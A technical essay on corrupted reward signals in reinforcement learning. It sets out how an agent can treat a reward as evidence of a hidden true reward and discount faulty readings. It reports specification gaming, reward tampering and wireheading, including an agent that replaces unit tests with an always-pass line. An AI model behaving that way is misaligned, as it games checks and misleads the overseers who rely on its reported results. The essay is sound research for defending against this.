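# Reward signals as evidence: inferring a hidden true reward and deciding which signals to discount

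## The gap between a reward signal and the reward it stands for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model. When it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number that scores the result, but nobody shows it the right action. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour toward actions that have tended to be followed by high scores.

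That number is often the only statement of the task that the agent gets, and it can be wrong. A programmer may write a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing, a sensor may break, or the agent may find a way to set the number itself. The *reward signal*, written r̂, is the number the agent receives. The *true reward*, written r, is the quantity that the signal should measure and that the agent should pursue. Everything between the two (a human evaluator, the scoring code, sensors, the transmission line) makes up the *reward channel*, and any systematic gap between signal and true reward is *corruption*. An agent can ignore the gap and maximise r̂, or it can treat r̂ as an observation from which to infer r, which it never sees.

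### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a house-cleaning robot, the state might be its position and the location of the dirt, the actions might be moving and vacuuming, and the reward might be a point for each clean room. The robot's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state.

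A good policy looks beyond the next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, defines the *return* as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a further power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward.

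Many algorithms work by estimating these values. Temporal-difference learning, one of the simplest, corrects its estimate V(s) for the state s after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r̂ + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached and η sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the surprise, which is the reward just received plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago. Textbooks write a plain r in this formula because the standard model doesn't distinguish the reward received from the true reward. The hat marks it as the received signal. The update takes that signal at face value, so if a broken sensor sends a 1 from a filthy room, V rises exactly as it would for a clean one.

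### Inferring what the agent cannot see

An agent in an MDP sees the whole state of the world, but real robots do not. In one of Murphy's examples, a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, and each may call for a different action. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles this by adding an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and uses it to choose its actions. *Attention when you need* (2025) describes a very small POMDP in which the world is in either a signal state or a noise state, and the agent cannot see which. The agent earns reward for reporting a real signal and is penalized for a false alarm. Its belief state can be written as one number, the probability that a signal is present.

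Bayes' rule says how an observation o should change the probability of a hypothesis h:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

A hypothesis becomes more probable to the extent that the observation was more likely under it than overall. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to being in the hall and being in the kitchen, and a door appears in 80% of images from the hall but 20% of those from the kitchen. If the robot sees a door, the probability that it is in the hall rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it sees a door in a second image, and each image depends only on the room, the probability rises to about 0.94.

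The room in this example is a *latent variable*, which the robot cannot observe directly and must infer from what it does observe. The starting probabilities and the two door frequencies form a *generative model*, a description of how hidden causes produce observations. The model gives the probability of an image in each room, and Bayes' rule uses it to infer the room from the image. The exact calculation soon becomes infeasible for anything much larger than two rooms, so engineers use approximations. A common one is a recurrent neural network, which compresses the past into a running summary. This often works well, although Murphy points out that such a network does not explicitly represent its own uncertainty and typically will not plan to gather information.

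An ordinary POMDP applies this machinery only to the state of the world, so a robot can be uncertain about which room it is in but has no way to represent uncertainty about its reward.

### Two readings of the reward signal

Extending the doubt to the reward requires a different view of the signal. The names used here for the two views come from a discussion under *Reward Function Design*, a post about which reward functions might produce well-behaved AI. On the *constitutive* reading, the agent's purpose is to obtain the signal. A state is good because it yields a high r̂, so there is nothing for the signal to be wrong about. On the *evidential* reading, the agent has some other purpose, and r̂ provides information about it.

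De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, compares inferring reward from a reward signal with sight. A person uses light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the light. The formal version changes the MDP slightly by adding a hidden parameter θ that determines what each step is really worth. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and picks actions by their expected worth under that belief.

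Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal r̂ always equals the true reward r and the agent's model includes that fact. The agent then has nothing left to infer about a reward once the signal arrives, and it learns from the same number it tries to maximize.

The readings also roughly agree when the signal is merely noisy. If r̂ is too high about as often as it is too low, the errors average out over many visits. De Font-Reaulx notes that plain temporal-difference learning, with no Bayesian apparatus, still converges to the true values in that case, at least when the agent can keep a separate table entry for each state. It fails when the signal misleads systematically, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal rewards sugar. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction: most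 methods allow for a noisy channel, but a corrupt one is harder because its output need not be right even on average. A stuck sensor, for example, repeats the same error on every visit, so averaging doesn't remove it. The added complexity of the evidential reading therefore has to be justified by how well it handles systematic errors.

One participant in the discussion under *Reward Function Design* questioned the usefulness of the distinction, arguing that a reward function is just whatever code sits in a certain slot of the algorithm, and that what the trained agent ends up caring about is a separate question whose answer varies with the algorithm. That seems right, since a network trained on r̂ might end up pursuing r̂, r, or neither. But the distinction is about what an algorithm computes. One program could maximise r̂, while another could assume r̂ = θ + ε, where ε is random error, and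 maximise its estimate of θ. The proponent of the distinction could not name a well-known algorithm that already does the latter in quite this form, though he thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted to it. The evidential reading is therefore best taken as a design that someone would have to build. Evolution may already have produced such a design. De Font-Reaulx thinks it has, and the essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends a similar view of human brains.

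### Three sources of error

*Misspecification* occurs when someone writes or rates the reward wrongly and everything then works as written. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

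The boat's reward channel counted targets correctly, but targets were the wrong thing to count. Everitt and colleagues describe r̂ and r as agreeing on most paths but differing in the loop, where the signal r̂ is high and the true reward r is zero. Anthropic uses the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the letter of the training but not its spirit. Others call it *reward hacking*, though that term has broadened to cover much else.

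*Sensory error* is different because the scoring rule may be sound, and the fault is in the hardware or software that delivers the reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot discovering that it gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor or overflows a memory buffer. The designers did not intend to reward showering, and no rule they wrote does so.

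In *tampering*, the agent interferes with the reward function or its inputs. The cleanest model of this is the *delusion box*, introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). An inner environment produces observations, which pass through the box before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves them unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes both a move in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. The agent can therefore rewrite its observations however it likes, including the reward, which is one component of them.

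What would a reward-maximising agent do with such a box? Rewards in the model run from 0 to 1, so the agent can program the box to report 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau also work out how sure of the box the agent has to be first. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Abstaining is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously supposes perfect reward in any world without a box. The first quantity overtakes the second once

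p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch to tampering with its reward signal by the time it is two-thirds sure. The higher this average, r̄, the surer the agent must be, but for any r̄ below 1 there is some level of confidence at which it switches. It loses little by switching, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. This form of tampering, which sets the signal high whatever happens in the world, is called *wireheading*.

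The result does not depend on rewards. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to reach a fixed goal will also use the box if it checks the goal against its observations, as will an agent built to predict its observations correctly. Of the four designs they compare, only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a standing reason to leave the box alone, because faked observations teach it nothing about that environment.

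In practice the categories overlap. *Reward Function Design* lists, as an example of specification gaming, a coding agent that earns points for passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. By the definitions used here that is tampering, since the agent altered what the reward function reads. The shower example can also fall into more than one category. A robot that gets under the water by accident has a sensory error, but if it goes back the next morning to short the sensor, it is tampering, even though the state and the reading are the same both times. The labels are still useful because the problems need different fixes. Waterproofing the sensor would not have helped with the boat, nor would a better definition of cleanliness fix the robot's problem. Tampering also means that a channel that is accurate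 today may become inaccurate because of what the agent learns to do.

But these cases look the same to an agent that observes only the reward signal, r̂. In each, r̂ is high in a state whose true reward is low, so Everitt and colleagues treat them all as a single formal problem.

### The robot in the shower

The running example is a house robot whose true reward is the cleanliness of the house and whose signal runs from 0 to 1. The robot gets a fairly high signal when it scrubs the kitchen and a steady 1 when it stands in the shower. A robot built on the constitutive reading should stay in the shower, since no signal is higher than 1. A robot built on the evidential reading can instead suppose that a short circuit caused the 1, which is then almost no evidence of how clean the floors are.

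If the robot supposes this, it *discounts* the reading. In what follows, discounting a reward means giving it less weight as evidence. This is separate from the discount factor γ, which sets how much less the robot values future rewards. The robot can discount the shower reading almost to zero and still value a clean house next year as highly as one today.

It is harder to explain why the robot should distrust the shower reward in particular. Everitt and colleagues have the robot also try baking cakes, and observe that, from its perspective, the cake reward might be corrupt and the shower reward genuine. The observed rewards alone fit both possibilities. A person watching could easily tell that the shower reward is the corrupt one, because they can see the water running over the sensor and know roughly what water does to electronics. The robot has a camera too, but whether it can use the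 camera to reach the same conclusion depends on the model that connects what it sees to what its reward sensor reports.

So the robot has to work out which of the rewards it seems to be getting are genuine and what to do about the rest.

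## How a generative model decides how far to trust a reward signal

The robot can single out the shower reward only if its model allows a reading of 1 to come from a fault in the channel as well as from a high true reward. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each cause is.

### Five variables

The *world state* s covers everything relevant to the robot's situation, including where the robot is, where the dirt is and how wet the bathroom is. The true reward r depends on s. The *channel condition* c, which is either working or broken, also depends on s, because sensors fail more often in showers than in hallways. The reward signal r̂ depends on r and c. The robot's other sensory cues x, such as camera images and a moisture reading, depend on s and sometimes on c, because a short circuit can give off heat or sparks.

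Each variable gets a probability given its direct causes, and the product is the joint model:

P(r, c, r̂, x | s) = P(r | s) × P(c | s) × P(r̂ | r, c) × P(x | s, c)

If the robot is also unsure of the state, it multiplies by P(s) and sums over the states it might be in. The third factor, P(r̂ | r, c), is the observation model for the reward.

We can draw such a model as a *Bayesian network*, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each missing arrow is an assumption. For instance, there is no arrow directly from s to r̂, so the state can influence the reading only by changing the true reward or the channel. If all five variables are binary, these assumptions reduce the numbers needed to specify the joint distribution from 31 to 13.

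A close relative of this network appears in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and Hutter (2016). In the notation used here, it is

P(u, s, r, r̂ | a) = P(u) × P(s | a) × P(r | s, u) × P(r̂ | s, r)

where a is the agent's action and u is a utility function, a rule that gives the true reward of every state. (The appendix prints the last factor with r and r̂ swapped, but its text uses the version above.) Because u is unknown, a reading in one state can teach the agent about rewards in others, which the shower model leaves inside P(r | s). There is no separate c. The channel's condition is part of s, in the form of a function that turns the true reward into the reading. And the action appears explicitly, so the agent can change the channel by acting.

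Everitt and Hutter note that an agent built on this distribution could choose the action with the highest expected r, which would probably solve the wireheading problem directly. They preferred a different design because they feared that P(r̂ | s, r) would be too hard to specify in most settings. A designer would have to know which states of the world interfere with the sensor, and may be unable to find those states if the agent represents them inside a neural network. This objection is serious, and it applies to the arithmetic below, which is easy but assumes that the robot already has a decent observation model, either from its designers or from learning.

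### The shower in numbers

Suppose r is 1 if the house is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The robot has done little work today, so it starts with a probability p = 0.1 that the house is clean. A working channel reports r, and a broken one always reports 1. Let b be the probability that the channel is broken, given everything the robot knows except the reading.

The sensor now reads 1. If the house is clean, that happens whether or not the channel works, which contributes p. If the house is dirty, only a broken channel gives a 1, which contributes (1 − p)b. So

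P(r = 1 | r̂ = 1) = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

This is 0.1/0.145, or 0.69, with b = 0.05, and 0.11 with b = 0.9. The result is easier to see in odds, the probability that the house is clean divided by the probability that it is dirty, because a reading of 1 multiplies those odds by 1/b.

| Probability that the channel is broken (b) | Factor applied to the odds (1/b) | Probability that the house is clean |
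|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 0.51 | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the robot discounts the signal completely and stays at its starting value of 0.1, because a fully discounted reward gives it no evidence either way.

The second row is what happens when the robot notices water on the sensor. Suppose water is 20 times likelier if the channel is broken than if it works. The odds of a fault were 1 to 19 and become 20 to 19, so b rises from 0.05 to about 0.51. The probability that the house is clean falls from 0.69 to about 0.18, although water on a sensor has no bearing on the state of the floors. (Strictly, the water causes the fault and not the reverse, so a careful modeller would put it in s and let P(c | s) rise. With matching numbers the answer is the same.)

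This is *explaining away*. Before the reading, a clean house and a broken channel are independent. A reading of 1 makes both more probable because either would explain it. The probability of a clean house rises from 0.1 to 0.69, and that of a broken channel from 0.05 to 0.34. The water then raises the probability of a broken channel to 0.91. Since a broken channel would explain the reading, the robot has little reason left to think the house is clean.

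*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives an everyday example. If the left half of a television picture turns solid blue, the viewer concludes that the set has failed, not that half of the object on screen has become a blue square. The viewer can infer this because televisions typically fail in that way. A viewer who had no idea how televisions fail could attribute the blue only to the object. A robot that knew nothing about wet sensors would have the same problem with its reward signal.

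### Ten readings in a row

The robot stays in the shower and gets ten readings of 1, while the house doesn't change. How much more confident should it be after the tenth reading than after the first?

If the channel has an independent 5% chance of failing at each step, a dirty house would produce ten false 1s in a row about once in ten trillion runs, so after ten 1s the house is almost certainly clean. Even with water on the sensor and b at 0.51, ten 1s would raise the probability that the house is clean to 0.99. But if a single fault persists, a channel that gives one false 1 will keep giving them, so further 1s add no evidence. The probability stays at 0.69, or at 0.18 with the water, however many readings the robot takes.

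Even a little doubt about the type of fault limits how confident the robot can become from repeated readings. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to faults being independent and 10% to their persisting. A dirty house can then produce an endless run of 1s with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and no number of readings will raise the probability that the house is clean above 0.96.

Engineers meet the same problem with ordinary sensors. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, a lecture by Lascarides at the University of Edinburgh, describes a robot whose battery meter reads 5, the maximum, twenty times in a row and then reads 0. If the robot's model allows only small measurement errors, the robot concludes that the battery is flat, and a second 0 makes it almost certain. A better model gives the meter a 3% chance of reading 0 when the battery is full. The robot then treats a single 0 as a probable glitch,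 but if the meter has failed permanently, it still eventually concludes that the battery is flat, because a long run of independent glitches is so improbable. Adding a variable for "meter broken", which has a tiny chance of becoming true at each step and then stays true, fixes this. The robot now treats a brief run of 0s as a probable fault, rejects that explanation if the meter returns to 5, and otherwise assumes that the battery is draining at its normal rate. If faults can last, the channel condition c must likewise depend on its value at the previous step. *A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* (de Kleer, Do and colleagues, 2008) adds that intermittent faults are among the hardest to diagnose, and that most earlier work on diagnosis ignored them.

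It also matters what a broken channel does. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, an instrument either reports the truth or is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability α whatever the facts. Repeated positive reports from one such instrument do raise confidence, because a randomiser would probably have slipped by now. If ω is the prior probability that an instrument is reliable, two reports from separate instruments are stronger evidence than two from the same one only when

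(1 − ω)(1 − α) < 1/2

So if a dubious instrument would seldom give a positive report by chance, taking a second reading from it can be better than taking one from another instrument. The shower sensor is at the opposite extreme, with α = 1, so the left side is 0 and a second sensor is always better.

*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers, and shows that independent sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones have a systematic bias. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* raises another problem, which is that a long run of identical reports never looks too good to be true in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because its reliable instruments make no random errors.

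Real sensors make errors, which changes the shower example. Suppose a working sensor reads correctly 90% of the time, and a broken one, with prior probability 0.05, always reads 1. The probability that the house is clean is 0.41 after one reading of 1 and 0.62 after three, but it then falls to 0.46 after ten and 0.27 after twenty. A working sensor should occasionally read 0 even in a clean house, so a long enough run of 1s is a reason to distrust the shower reward.

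Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect when one instrument tests several consequences of a hypothesis. For example, the robot might try a new detergent that has a 50% chance of working. A room has a 30% chance of coming clean if the detergent works and a 1% chance if it does not. The sensor has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable sensor reports "clean" 90% of the time, whether or not the room is clean. One report of success raises the probability that the detergent works to 57%. A report of success in a second room lowers it to 53%, because the two reports together are stronger evidence that the sensor is unreliable than that the detergent works.

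### Correcting random noise

When errors strike independently and the robot knows how often, it does not have to judge each reading. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. Take true rewards of 0 and 1. Let e₁ be the probability that a true 1 arrives as a 0, and e₀ the probability that a true 0 arrives as a 1. The learner replaces what it receives with a *surrogate reward*:

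(1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)  if r̂ = 1

−e₀ / (1 − e₀ − e₁)  if r̂ = 0

With e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.2, a reading of 1 becomes 8/7 and a reading of 0 becomes −2/7. On average, a state worth 1 then yields 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1, and a state worth 0 yields 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0. For more than two reward levels, the error rates form a *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that reward Rⱼ is observed as Rₖ. The surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, where R is the vector of possible rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the right values when it uses these surrogate rewards.

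The correction increases variance. In the two-reward case, the upper bound on the experience the learner needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)². That is about 2 in the example, and 25 if both error rates are 0.4. When the two rates sum to 1, a reading of 1 is equally likely whichever reward is true, and the formula divides by zero. A learner that makes no correction also does badly near that point. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) trained agents to find goals on a 20-by-20 grid while an adversary randomly flipped the sign of the goal reward. The agents could no longer find the goals once the adversary flipped more than 40% of the rewards. At 40%, the average goal reward is a fifth of its true size.

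Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates during training, so the rates need not be known in advance. For each state and action, the learner treats the most common observed reward as the true one and counts how often the observed rewards differ from it. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart with a top score of 200, one standard algorithm under heavy noise scored 17 without corrections and 189 with corrections based on the estimated rates. On five Atari games, at error rates of 10% and 30%, these corrections raised average scores by about 80%, though the score on one game, Seaquest, fell from 409 to 262 at the 30% rate.

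Even for random noise, the method requires each state and action to have a fixed true reward, because otherwise the learner cannot tell noise from real variation. It also requires a finite number of reward levels, so continuous rewards have to be put into bins. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) relax some of these requirements in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. They train a network to predict the distribution of readings from the state, the action and the next state, so that similar situations can share evidence, and they also infer a suitable number of bins. Their methods achieved or tied for the highest return in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best rival.

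Neither method would get the robot out of the shower, because both assume that the error depends only on the true reward and not on where the agent is. The most common reading in the shower is 1, so a majority vote finds no errors there. Supplying the correct error rates would not help either. For a channel that sticks at 1 in 5% of cases, the rates are e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 0.05, so the correction leaves a reading of 1 unchanged and turns a reading of 0 into −0.05. The correction relies on these negative values to offset the false 1s, but the robot never gets a reading of 0 in the shower.

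*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on language models trained with automatic answer-checkers, makes the same distinction. If a checker wrongly passes a fraction ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly fails a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones, independently of the answers' other features, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but the strength of the push is scaled by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Errors that depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, are different because the model can learn to produce that feature.

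### When a signal deserves little weight

For a systematic fault the robot has to return to the channel condition. If a working channel reports r exactly and the output of a broken one has nothing to do with r, the robot's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate of r = w × r̂ + (1 − w) × (estimate of r without the signal)

The weight w is the probability that the channel is working, given the reading and all the other cues. Discounting a reward means lowering w. By Bayes' rule,

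w / (1 − w) = [(1 − b) × P(r̂ | working)] / [b × P(r̂ | broken)]

In the shower w is 0.66 before the robot notices the water and 0.09 afterwards.

The signal loses most of its weight when a fault predicts the reading better than a working channel does, even after allowing for how rare faults are. A short circuit from the water drives the sensor to its maximum, so it explains a reading of exactly 1 much better than a reading of 0.73. The hypothesis that a broken sensor might show anything explains no single reading very well, because it has to spread its probability over every possible reading. If the sensor has a hundred levels, each gets 1%.

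The robot's own actions can change b before any reading arrives. Scrubbing the floor makes a clean house more probable and doesn't affect the sensor, whereas taking a screwdriver to the sensor does the reverse. If b is 0.001 after scrubbing, a reading of 1 means the house is clean with probability 0.99. If b is 0.99 after the work with the screwdriver, the same reading leaves the probability at about 0.10. Everitt and Hutter go further and assume that the channel stays sound unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The agent could then tell which rewards to trust almost entirely from its record of its own actions. This assumption seems too strong for the house robot, which could walk into the shower without thinking about its sensor, and they concede that an agent with no incentive to delude itself may still do so by accident.

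The robot can also check a reward against its expected consequences. If the house is clean, the robot's camera should find no crumbs and its dust bin should stop filling. Suppose the sensor is dry but the robot sees crumbs, which are ten times as likely in a dirty house. The probability that the house is clean drops from 0.69 to 0.18. Water on the sensor had almost the same effect, because it made a fault more likely and the reading less reliable. The crumbs are direct evidence of dirt, and because they conflict with the reading, they also raise the probability of a fault to 0.83. The robot can therefore infer that the channel is probably faulty without knowing the cause.

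This depends on the fault not affecting the cues. If the short circuit also freezes the camera on an old picture of a clean floor, the camera's agreement with the reward sensor is no evidence that the floor is clean. P(x | s, c) includes c to allow for faults that also affect the cues.

### Deciding whether two signals share a cause

Perception research has a well-tested version of this calculation. When a ventriloquist's dummy moves its mouth, the audience hears the voice come from the dummy. The eyes locate things more precisely than the ears, so it makes sense to let sight correct hearing, but only if both come from the same place. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, modelled an observer who has to work out both where a sound is and whether it shares a cause with a light.

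In their generative model, a light and a sound have a common source with probability p_common. If so, nature draws one position for both, and otherwise it draws two. Each sense then adds its own random error. The observer uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that there was one source, and the estimated position of the sound is

P(one source) × (position from both cues) + P(two sources) × (position from hearing alone)

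This has the same form as the robot's weighted average. The judgment about the cause determines how much one signal can influence the estimate, and that judgment depends on how well the signals agree.

Nineteen people saw brief flashes and heard brief noises at five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre, and reported the position of each. The model has four adjustable parameters and accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses. A model that always fused the two signals explained only 56% of the variance in how far the light shifted the perceived position of the sound. The fitted errors were about 2° for sight and 9° for hearing, and p_common was 0.28. With those values, and the light straight ahead, the probability of a common source is 0.39 if the observer senses the sound in the same place, 0.31 if it seems 10° away, 0.14 at 20° and 0.03 at 30°. *Coupling Causal Inference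 and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of later experiments, reports that integration also declines gradually with distance in humans and other primates, and is partial at intermediate distances.

The experiments show that this sort of inference works quickly and without conscious effort. They also support adjusting a signal's weight by degree over either accepting it in full or rejecting it. But they concern sights and sounds, so they are not evidence that brains treat rewards this way.

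### Dismissing a reward that was real

The assumptions that protect the robot from a false reward can also make it ignore a true one. Suppose a cleaning firm cleaned the house while the robot was charging. The robot knows it has done no cleaning, so it starts with p = 0.001. With b = 0.05, a reading of 1 raises the probability of a clean house to only 0.02. If the robot thinks that faults persist, further readings won't change this estimate, and it will keep scrubbing clean floors even though its sensor is working correctly.

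Lascarides's battery meter example has the same weakness. The robot attributes a reading of 0 to the meter whenever an empty battery is much less probable than the 3% chance of a glitch. It does the same calculation when the battery really has died without warning, and so reaches the wrong answer. Any surprising success can be mistaken for a fault in the same way. If a robot stumbles on a far better way to clean, its reward will jump in a way it could not have predicted from its past, and a model that already includes possible faults will attribute the jump to one of them.

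Discarding suspect readings makes matters worse, because the readings that remain are the ones that agreed with the robot's expectations. Körding and colleagues found signs of this kind of selection in people. When listeners decided that a light and a sound had separate sources, they tended to place the sound too far from the light. They had judged the sources to be separate because random hearing error made the sound seem farther from the light on those trials. A robot that weights every reading avoids this selection, although a badly wrong prior will still give it bad weights.

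The robot needs an observation that would differ depending on whether the sensor is faulty or the reward is real. It could dry the sensor and read it again, or carry it into a cellar that the robot knows is filthy. If the sensor still reads 1 in the cellar, it is broken. If it reads 0, it is not stuck there, but the fault may exist only under running water. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by giving each state its own corruption function, so that any true reward can become a 1 in the shower while rewards elsewhere stay unchanged. A sensor with that fault would pass every test in the cellar and fail again on the next visit to the shower. Reward readings alone cannot rule this out without some assumption about how faults in different places are related.

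## Learning the model from sensory data

In the shower calculations, a designer had already named the variables and supplied their probabilities. A real robot starts with camera images and reward readings, and must learn which hidden states produce them. Current methods do this well, but it is less clear what would make any part of a learned state represent the true reward.

### A world model of the Dreamer family

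A *world model* is a learned generative model that predicts what an agent will observe after each of its actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns such a model and then practises on its predictions. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum.

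DreamerV3 consists of several neural networks that learn together. An *encoder* compresses each image x into a code z. A *sequence model* keeps a running memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, code and action. From this memory alone, a dynamics predictor guesses the next code before the image arrives. The memory and the code together form the latent state. A *decoder* tries to rebuild the image from the latent state, and a *reward head* tries to predict the reward from it. The main part of the training loss is

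−ln P(x | h, z) − ln P(r̂ | h, z) − ln P(continue | h, z)

where the last term concerns whether the episode goes on. Each term is large when the networks gave a low probability to what actually happened. Two further terms keep the encoder and the dynamics predictor in agreement, so that the model can run forward without images.

The model has to learn about rooms and crumbs from sensory data alone. If the robot leaves a dirty kitchen and returns ten minutes later, a model that still has the dirt in memory will predict the next image better than one that has lost it. Training favours better predictions, so it favours retaining this information.

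The policy then learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps, with states from the dynamics predictor and rewards from the reward head. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the sixteenth step and learns partly from recorded rewards.

Rewards do little to shape the latent state. When Hafner's team stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from influencing it, performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, separate learning the latent state from learning rewards more sharply. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learns to predict video with no rewards at all. It then trains a reward head on the rewards recorded in a fixed dataset, and finally improves its policy entirely in imagination. It obtained Minecraft diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and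 keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. In this design, only the recorded numbers that the head learns to predict determine which part of a latent state means "reward".

### What the reward head learns

*DreamerPro* (2021) writes out the generative model behind the Dreamer agents. At each step, the latent state produces an image and, separately, a reward. The reward is just another observation to predict, and the model has no variable for a true reward r or a channel condition c.

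The loss is lowest when the head's predictions match how often each reading really occurs in each state. In terms of the earlier model, a perfect head therefore learns

P(r̂ | s) = sum over r and c of P(r | s) × P(c | s) × P(r̂ | r, c)

which blends the true reward with the faults of the channel. Take the shower with a 0.1 probability that the house is clean and a 0.9 probability that the channel is broken. The sensor reads 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. A perfect head predicts an average reward of 0.91 there, although the expected true reward is 0.1. More data and a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to 0.91.

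The latent state may well include the water, because the camera shows it. In the hand-built model, water on the sensor lowered the weight of the reading, but the reward head learns only that water goes with high readings, so the imagined robot heads for the shower. Splitting the head into one network for r and another for c would not fix this by itself, because a reliable channel with a true reward averaging 0.91 fits the readings equally well.

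*DreamSmooth* (2023) reports that real reward heads also often fail to predict rare rewards. In Crafter, a game with 24 sources of such rewards, the head failed to predict most of them, even though the game is deterministic and fully observable. The suspected cause is the squared-error loss that such heads typically use. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives in one of ten video frames and the head cannot determine which. If it predicts 1 in a single frame and 0 in the rest, its expected total squared error is 1.8. If it predicts 0 throughout, the error is 1, and the best possible prediction, 0.1 in every frame, only lowers this to 0.9. A head may therefore miss rare rewards, whether they are true or false.

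Errors in the predicted states can also mislead a policy that trains in imagination, even if its reward head is perfect and its sensor works correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, but it also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem.

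To learn the true reward, an agent must assume something about how that reward relates to the data. Several methods do this, differing mainly in what they assume.

### Decoding a hidden reward from feedback

Interaction-grounded learning works without a reward signal. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider cases such as a prosthetic arm whose user's brain activity shows satisfaction or annoyance in a pattern that the arm does not know in advance. In each round, the learner sees a context, takes one of K actions and receives a *feedback vector* y, such as a brain recording. The action also earns a hidden reward r of 0 or 1.

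The learner trains a policy π and a *reward decoder* ψ, which turns the feedback into a number between 0 and 1. If it simply maximized the decoded reward, a decoder that always outputs 1 would win. It instead maximizes the margin over a policy that it knows to be bad, such as choosing at random:

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

Here V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward under π. The crucial assumption is *conditional independence*: given r, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. A satisfied user, for example, produces the same kind of brain signal whatever the arm did to satisfy them. The objective then equals

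[V(π) − V(π_bad)] × [average ψ when r = 1 − average ψ when r = 0]

where V(π) is the true average reward. The first bracket depends only on the policy and the second only on the decoder, so the learner can improve both without ever seeing r.

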